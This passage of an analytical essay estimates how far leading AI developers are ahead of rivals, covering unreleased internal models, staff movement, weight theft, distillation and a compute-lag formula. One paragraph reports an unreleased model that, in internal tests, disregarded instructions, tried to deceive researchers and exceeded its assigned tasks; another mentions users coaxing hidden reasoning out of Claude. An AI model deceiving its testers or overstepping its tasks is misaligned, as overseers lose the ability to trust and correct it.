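| 24 March 2026 | 30 | Anthropic, by 28 days |
| 24 February 2026 | 58 | Neither |
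| 17 September 2025 | 218 | OpenAI, by 160 days |

The same two release dates could therefore mean that Anthropic led by almost two months or that OpenAI led by more than five. A 218-day delay seems unlikely now that these companies release models so often, but a delay of one or two months wouldn't be unusual. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. The calculation would favour Anthropic too much if the version its staff had in February was weaker than the one it announced in April, and scaling01 couldn't tell whether it was.

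Some finished models are never released to the public. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, writes that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

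From late September until mid-November, OpenAI probably had a more capable model than any it sold. When Fable 5.2 came out, it was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best model may have been smaller. Whether to count GPT-6.1 Astra depends on the purpose of the comparison. A government worried about what OpenAI could do with its strongest system should count it, but OpenAI could hardly have relied on it for important work, because it deceived its testers.

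### What outsiders can learn about internal models

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing what it has done. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Linford (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Such results show that a strong model exists, but not when its developer finished it or how good it is at anything else.

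System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, can be more exact. The February date used above comes from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. But a developer normally publishes the card when it announces the model, so readers can use it to correct an estimate of the gap only after the announcement, and a model that its developer shelves may never get a card.

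Outside testers occasionally see models before release. Epoch AI's data include results for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The data also include an unreleased Google system from May 2026, AI co-mathematician, but it has no ECI score, so it doesn't affect any estimate of the gap between companies.

Everyone else has to rely on leaks and guesswork. They learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests from a Wall Street Journal report. In July, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and thought the companies might be holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons-related capabilities. Both models were out by early September, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't confirm it. Rival companies can read the same documents and news reports, but they can't query an unreleased model or train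 on its answers.

### Whether developers should disclose them

Governments that base policy on the gaps between public releases may be badly misinformed. In the example above, a minister who looked only at release dates would think OpenAI was 47 days ahead, when it might have been two months behind or five months ahead. If the government wanted to know how long a company could pause before a competitor overtook it, an error of that size could make the answer useless. Early disclosure would also give people outside the company more time to prepare for a dangerous capability. And if companies knew what their rivals had in-house, they might be less likely to rush out of fear that someone else was far ahead, though an alarming disclosure could just as easily make them rush more.

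The main drawback of disclosure is that it shows rivals what is possible, as Hiroshima showed the Soviet government. An announcement could also make a company's model weights a more attractive target for thieves. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate, because outsiders could not check scores for a model that only the company's staff could run. Even an honest score could mislead if the model was still changing.

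Companies could avoid much of this by reporting privately to a government testing body such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute. The report could give the date staff first used a model and the model's scores on a few agreed tests, without describing how the company built it. The testing body could then calculate the gaps by first internal use, but only if every leading company took part, because the formula requires both companies' holding times. Calculating the gap between the United States and China would also require dates from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to supply them.

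## How research ideas, staff and stolen files reach rivals

Rivals can learn the ideas behind a finished model even if the company that built it keeps the model to itself. Its staff publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other laboratories, and its products give rivals clues. Thieves may also steal what the company keeps secret. The speeds in the table are rough because hardly anyone has measured them.

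| Route | What the follower gets | How soon | What the follower must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method, often in enough detail to copy | On the day of publication, which may be long after the discovery | Adapt the method and train a model |
| Staff changing employer | Working know-how, including what failed | Weeks or months | Rebuild the software and train a model |
| Informal talk | Hints about which approach works | Days or weeks | Work out the details, test them and train a model |
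| Studying a product | What the model can do, and clues to how | From release | Guess the method, test it and train a model |
| Knowing that something is possible | Confidence that the effort will pay off | At once | Nearly all the research, and the training |
| Stolen secrets | Code, designs or training methods | When the thief hands them over | Train a model |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | When the copy is complete | Find enough chips to run it |

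Rivals can also train on a product's answers, which the next section covers.

### Papers and people

Publication can reveal the most, but the developer controls its timing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories mathematically. If they all publish every finding immediately, none can get ahead. If they delay publication, each has a head start on its own findings for the length of the delay. A company that waits six months to publish a method therefore has a six-month head start on it, unless rivals learn of it some other way.

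Published findings can also be wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The rule recommended too little data, partly because the researchers had derived it from small models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 compute levels, the correction cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7. Rivals that copied the original rule would have wasted compute too, though it is unclear which companies copied it.

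Staff who change employer can bring knowledge that isn't in any paper, such as which experiments failed. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, notes that a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Researchers who left Meta helped found the French company Mistral in 2023, and by December it had released Mixtral 8x7B, which raised hopes that open models would soon reach GPT-4's level. Meta had published much of its work, so it is hard to tell how much of Mistral's speed came from what its founders already knew.

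Staff also move towards the leaders. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A follower may gain a lot from one well-informed recruit, but over time the leading American companies probably gain more talent than they lose.

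### Copying from an outline

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how closely a follower can match a system from an outline of its design. DeepMind demonstrated it at a competition in late 2020 but described the design only broadly. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on the competition's measure of average accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

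The academics knew AlphaFold 2's main components but not its exact architecture or training methods. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Without them, the team had got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months. Ho estimates that the team also used only about half as much compute as DeepMind, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

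The best-known case in language models is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites this as evidence that outsiders can replicate an advance with little information, and concludes that restricting ideas should not be a main strategy for regulating frontier AI.

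But rivals had received plenty of clues before September. Cloutier and colleagues mention a paper on rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his work on reasoning. By mid-2024, they say, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer. Ho has heard that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This is hearsay, but plausible if Anthropic was already working on something similar.

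The 130 days also exclude any time OpenAI held o1 before announcing it. R1 was only a partial match on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, about 12 points behind, so they date the full match to May 2025.

Copying the first successful chatbots took much longer. Anyone could try ChatGPT after its launch in November 2022. Yet Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in mid-2023, scored little more than half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same authors' scale for that period, and Meta closed the gap only in July 2024. Meta was rich, so a shortage of money can't explain the delay. More likely, followers still had to collect data, build large clusters of chips and learn to manage training runs of that size. By the time o1 came out, the best of them had done all this and could concentrate on the new idea.

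### The training run that copying leaves

The follower's delay has three parts:

catch-up time = time to learn of the idea + time to make it work + time to train a model.

Ho argues that even if followers knew how to copy a closed model's innovations on the day of its release, they would still need a new training run of perhaps three months. The leader would make further progress in the meantime.

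That estimate does not fit the quickest cases. DeepSeek built R1 by training an existing model, V3, further. If it had started from nothing on 12 September and needed a three-month run, it would have had only about 40 days to work out how o1 worked. Z.ai likewise got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in under two months by keeping the same base model. Three months is a reasonable estimate for an idea that changes training from the beginning, such as a new architecture. Ideas that affect only the later stages can spread faster, so leads that rest on them should be shorter.

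Followers also have to find out what works. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Ho takes this as a sign that copying doesn't spare them most of the research. Some of those experiments may test their own ideas, so the spending is only indirect evidence.

Ho also argues that ideas flow both ways. Leading companies read academic papers and can study open models in detail, and researchers move in both directions. He cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Ho admits that this isn't directly comparable with catching up in AI, but he doubts that effects of this size could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

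This is a good reason to doubt that followers will overtake the leader by copying, but a weaker reason to expect a long lead. A follower has more to learn from the leader than the reverse, and one with equal compute that copied every idea immediately would trail by roughly one training run.

### Whether a copied idea helps a smaller laboratory

Copying matters less if the best ideas work well only on a large budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring each method's compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one reaches it with

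C / f(C),

then f(C) is the gain. For some methods f is the same at every scale. For a scale-dependent method, f changes with C.

An earlier study led by Ho estimated that the compute efficiency of training language models rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. They estimated a total gain of under 100-fold at small scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test.

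The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, seems to explain most of the difference. It needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute levels gives a 352-fold gain. Together, the Transformer and the corrected rule on data account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. That progress amounts to a 3,360-fold gain, well short of 22,000.

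Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a longer comparison based on the same research. From 2017 to 2025, methods improved efficiency by a factor of 21,400 for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but by a factor of only 155 for a developer stuck at 10¹⁸ operations per training run. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work, found that methods improved efficiency by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size stayed fixed.

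A smaller laboratory can still benefit a lot from a copied idea. Forethought reports that the Transformer's efficiency gain rose from about 6-fold to about 28-fold when compute increased a hundredfold. On that trend, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would get less than half of the leader's gain. But if both adopt the idea, the leader moves further ahead in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

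A laboratory's compute also affects which ideas it can discover. Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Forethought adds that such improvements become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer, somebody would soon find it, because even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM on today's hardware. Secrecy should therefore protect a leader better against small laboratories than against rivals with nearly as much compute.

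The evidence for this comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also cover only methods invented by 2023, before reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a laboratory with less compute could make good use of reasoning, at least. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1.

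### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

A rival that steals the weights ends the developer's lead at that level of capability, but one that steals the training method only shortens the lead, because it must still train a model. In the example from the first section, Alder's lead over the foreign laboratory runs from 1 January to 1 August. If the laboratory steals Alder's training method on 1 February and needs three months to train a model with it, it catches up on 1 May, and the lead falls from seven months to four. If it steals the weights on 1 February instead, the lead is only one month.

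Alder might still reach the next level first, since a rival that has its model does not necessarily know how to build a better one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries that this advantage will disappear once the stolen model can itself do AI research. China could then use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by being less cautious.

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that using such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. But a thief with few chips could run only a few copies, so the original developer could still get much more work out of the same model.

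Weights are easier to guard than ideas. RAND notes that weights can take up terabytes, and that most staff who use a model don't need to be able to copy it. Many more people need to know the architecture. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI laboratories, adds in the talk *Security* (2025) that an algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code.

RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model's weights, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, Mistral's in 2024. Both leaks made the weights permanently public. Neither model was as capable as GPT-4, so the leaks shortened the public's lag behind the most capable models but did not eliminate it.

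Aschenbrenner thought that in a few years the better algorithms of American laboratories might be worth as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times larger. He expected China to steal them, because he considered infiltrating the laboratories "trivial". Public Chinese models have continued to trail American ones by months, so there is no sign that theft has closed the gap. But stolen methods may have kept the gap from growing, and a government with stolen weights would have good reason to hide them.

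The evidence on security mostly supports his concern. RAND's five security levels run from stopping amateurs at level 1 to withstanding a top-priority attack by a leading state at level 5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, which should stop criminal gangs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that the two companies were still at or just below level 3.

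Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had written that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company does not necessarily give access to its weights, but a state could devote far more people and money to the attempt.

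The most prominent prosecution concerned hardware secrets rather than model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages about the company's chips and supercomputers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. He was setting up an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

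A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge upheld the theft counts and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

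Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still copied files for about eleven months. Designs for chips and data centres help a rival only once somebody has built the hardware, so a theft like this would affect a lead much more slowly than stealing a training method would.

Better security slows research. Thiergart thinks that dividing staff into small groups that can't share information, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much for AI companies to keep up. If such rules slowed a company's research by 10%, it would lose about five weeks of progress a year. It would gain on its rivals only if the rules delayed them by more than that.

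## Distillation: training on a stronger model's answers

A rival with no spies or recruits inside a leading company can learn from the company's model by paying to use it. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's skills, but the teacher's weights and training methods stay secret. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepts that use as legitimate but objects to rivals who distil without permission. Such rivals could shorten a lead, depending on how much of the leader's progress they can get this way.

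### From a query to a trained model

A developer usually distils a rival's model in four steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, that call for the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an API (a paid connection that lets other software query a model), and saves the answers. If it can, it also saves the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering.
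3. It filters the answers. Automatic checks can run the code or compare a solution with a known result, and the developer throws out whatever is wrong, repetitive or badly written.
4. It fine-tunes the student, which means continuing its training on the remaining answers. Each adjustment of the weights makes the student slightly more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

The student then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The teacher can score these attempts, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude do so. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics of CAISI's tests, doubts that this achieves much. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that models are messy graders and that the strongest ones cost too much to use this way.

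"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Suppose a teacher that has written "The patient's temperature" gives 60% to "rose", 30% to "fell" and 10% to "was". In classic distillation, the student learns from all three numbers. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, training minimises

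−Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A developer that has only the teacher's text sees a single token w*, say "rose", and minimises

−log q(w*).

If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to p, the second quantity averages out to the first over many answers. A developer without the probabilities can therefore train the student towards the same goal, but needs more answers. Rivals of a closed model have to work this way because commercial APIs don't reveal the probabilities that classic distillation requires, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

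### How much a student gains

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence when it distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, MATH is a set of easier contest problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The sizes include only the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
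|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1's odds of solving an AIME problem were only about 1.5 times those of the largest student, and almost ten times those of the smallest. The smallest student still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but its 34% on GPQA was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A single test can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

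DeepSeek's transfer from R1 used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this classic distillation, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, which a rival with API access could also do. However, a rival training on a closed model's answers would usually lack the full reasoning that R1 provided, because companies with closed models now hide most of their models' reasoning.

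According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs, compared with 71.8% when Anthropic used summaries of the reasoning instead. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by about nine points. The comparison doesn't show how much distillation helped overall, which would depend on the student's score beforehand.

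Ho has also tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The Qwen results suggest a saving of several times on GPQA and of a hundredfold or more on MATH, and Ho considers such a large difference a reason not to rely on single tests. He prefers two examples that cover more skills:

- Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit.
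- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

From these examples, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can save compute several-fold across a broad range of skills. The first example is about training data and the second about model size, and neither converts exactly into compute. He doubts that the saving is large enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. A fourfold saving, for instance, would still leave the follower short by a factor of 2.5.

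Distillation may also matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that a teacher's answers mostly give the student a starting point, and the big gains come later, when the student practises on tasks with checkable answers. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute.

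Distilling before reinforcement learning can still save a lot of computing. If a student solves a hard task once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 16 attempts will contain no success about 98% of the time, so there is nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to one in ten, 81% of batches will contain at least one success. Beren thinks developers seldom get stuck for lack of successes, and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models, so Beren has first-hand experience of the method but also an interest in defending it.

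Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a new field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude, which it does not sell in China. In a 10 June letter, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of the range Lambert suggests.

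| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half the amount used to distil R1 into Qwen, and in Interconnects, Lambert judged that it would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. MiniMax's total is far larger, even on Ho's more cautious estimate of 100 billion tokens. Lambert thought the amounts taken by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model. His own team had used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training Olmo 3. But nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how many of Claude's answers they kept after filtering.

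Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and the company competes with the laboratories it accused. But its account is specific enough to be believable, and the companies could have disputed the details.

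On 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, added StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies, bringing the total to six. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data, and that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not allege that the government ordered them.

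Some of the alleged teachers came out too late to have helped much with the models they were reportedly used to train. The agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. CyberScoop reports that DeepSeek distilled Grok 4 and other models to train models including R1, but Grok 4 came out almost six months after R1. Moonshot and DeepSeek could still have used Fable 5 and Grok 4 in later training.

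Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is the best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. It reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used GPT-4o mini to translate them, and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models, then refining and scoring it. Chinese government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distil American models.

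The review shows that distilling American models is common in China and done quite openly. Most of its examples are academic projects or small models, so they provide little evidence of how much the leading Chinese models depend on distillation.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and China's foreign ministry called them "groundless". In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

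### Whether distillation keeps the gap small

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some analysts credit efficiency. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, who says Chinese laboratories found ways to do about a tenth as many calculations in attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others. This is a good explanation of why Chinese models are cheap to run. It explains their skills less directly, although a laboratory that saves compute on attention can use it for more training. Efficiency and distillation are compatible,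 since a developer short of chips has good reason to pursue both.

Lambert's published views on distillation are not entirely consistent. On 17 February, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that constant distillation probably explained much of how open models kept up. About a week later, after Anthropic's accusations, he wrote in Interconnects that he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models, and that its effect on their lag would be hard to measure.

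Epoch's averages also barely show the narrowing that the official's claim depends on. Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year or more behind on most measures since late 2024, when the campaigns supposedly began. Distillation may instead have kept the gap from widening while American companies spent far more on compute. That is probably its main effect on the length of the lead so far, but nobody has estimated it in months.

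### Limits on catching up this way

A student that only imitates its teacher can't surpass it. In the formula above, training is finished when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect copy has the same weaknesses. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers relaxes this limit somewhat. If a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, eight attempts will include a correct one about 98% of the time. A student trained only on the correct answers could learn to solve the problem more reliably than the teacher, and reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. Lambert mentions a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

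Followers have a harder time overtaking the leader, because by the time they have trained on one model's answers, the leader is usually working on the next model. They also have to find out which answers help. Researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make the student model worse, and in open research the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Distilled models may be better at familiar tests than at other work. According to Ho, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

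The leader can also keep its model in-house, which delays distillation by a month for every month it waits. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so Alibaba must have been learning from weaker Claude models.

Withholding a model does little good if a competitor sells one that is nearly as capable. Since April, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, which is nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and the US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling it, among other models. Whether or not Z.ai needed GPT-5.5 to build GLM-5.3, Anthropic alone could not have kept rivals from distilling a model nearly as capable as its own.

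### What companies and governments have done

In February, Anthropic described three defenses against distillation: tighter checks on new accounts, information sharing with other laboratories, and software that looks for suspicious patterns of use. Bans alone had not worked well, because resellers replaced each banned account with another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests.

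Later measures focused on the model's reasoning. Claude's API returns this reasoning in encrypted form, but users could sometimes get Claude to reveal it by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's newest models reject requests that combine encrypted reasoning with an altered conversation, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. The rule applies to every API account using Fable 5.2 and, for several other models, to accounts opened since 31 August. Anthropic also restricts accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for the requests it blocks.

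Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new defenses cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That may still leave a determined distiller with enough. A campaign that once drew 100 billion tokens would now get 1 to 10 billion, and DeepSeek used 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into Qwen. Distillers can also move to other companies' models, and the figures cover only what Anthropic can detect.

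These defences reduce revenue and burden legitimate users. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Legitimate developers whose software edits earlier messages must rewrite that software or do without Claude's earlier reasoning. The US agencies suggested going further and secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would unknowingly get worse answers.

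Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. One bill in Congress would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models, and a proposed defence bill would bar the military from using models substantially derived from them. Such laws would reduce the companies' sales but wouldn't stop them from querying American models.

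Observers disagree about how much stopping distillation would slow the followers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Beren adds that Chinese labs could pay human experts to write training examples, as American labs do, and that they use models instead mainly because models are much cheaper.

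The first sign of an actual delay came in late November. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account of one model, and a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters would have been demanding to build anyway. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model a quarter of that size. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, their lag should grow noticeably in 2027, but the cause will be hard to establish because new American chip restrictions took effect on 19 November.

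## How a shortage of computing power becomes months of delay

A developer with less compute than the leader can usually build the same thing later, because the cost of any given result keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, so a developer with $5 to spend was about four years behind one with $1,000. The same progress also lets the developer with $1,000 build something better than before, which is why Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep reaching new capabilities first.

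### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. Copying and distillation let the follower reach a given capability with E times less compute than it would otherwise need, so its remaining disadvantage is R/E. If the effective compute of both developers grows g-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R/E. That takes

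lag in years = log(R/E) / log(g).

For example, if R = 10, E = 3 and g = 10, the remaining disadvantage is about 3.3-fold. Effective compute grows that much in 0.52 years, so the lag is about six months. Without any copying, E is 1 and the lag is 12 months. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Illustrative values | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| R = 10, E = 3, g = 10 | 6.3 |
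| E = 1 (no copying) | 12.0 |
| E = 5 | 3.6 |
| R = 5 | 2.7 |
| R = 20 | 9.9 |
| R = 100 | 18.3 |
| g = 3 | 13.2 |
| g = 50 | 3.7 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of R adds the same amount of time, 3.6 months when g is 10. A long lead from compute alone therefore requires a very large compute advantage. With E = 3 and g = 10, a two-year lead would take 300 times the follower's compute. Faster progress also shortens the lag in months.

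### Putting in current estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Growth in software efficiency, which includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two central figures gives g = 50.

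| Software gain per year | g | Lag with E = 3 | Lag with E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8 | 6.9 months | 13.3 months |
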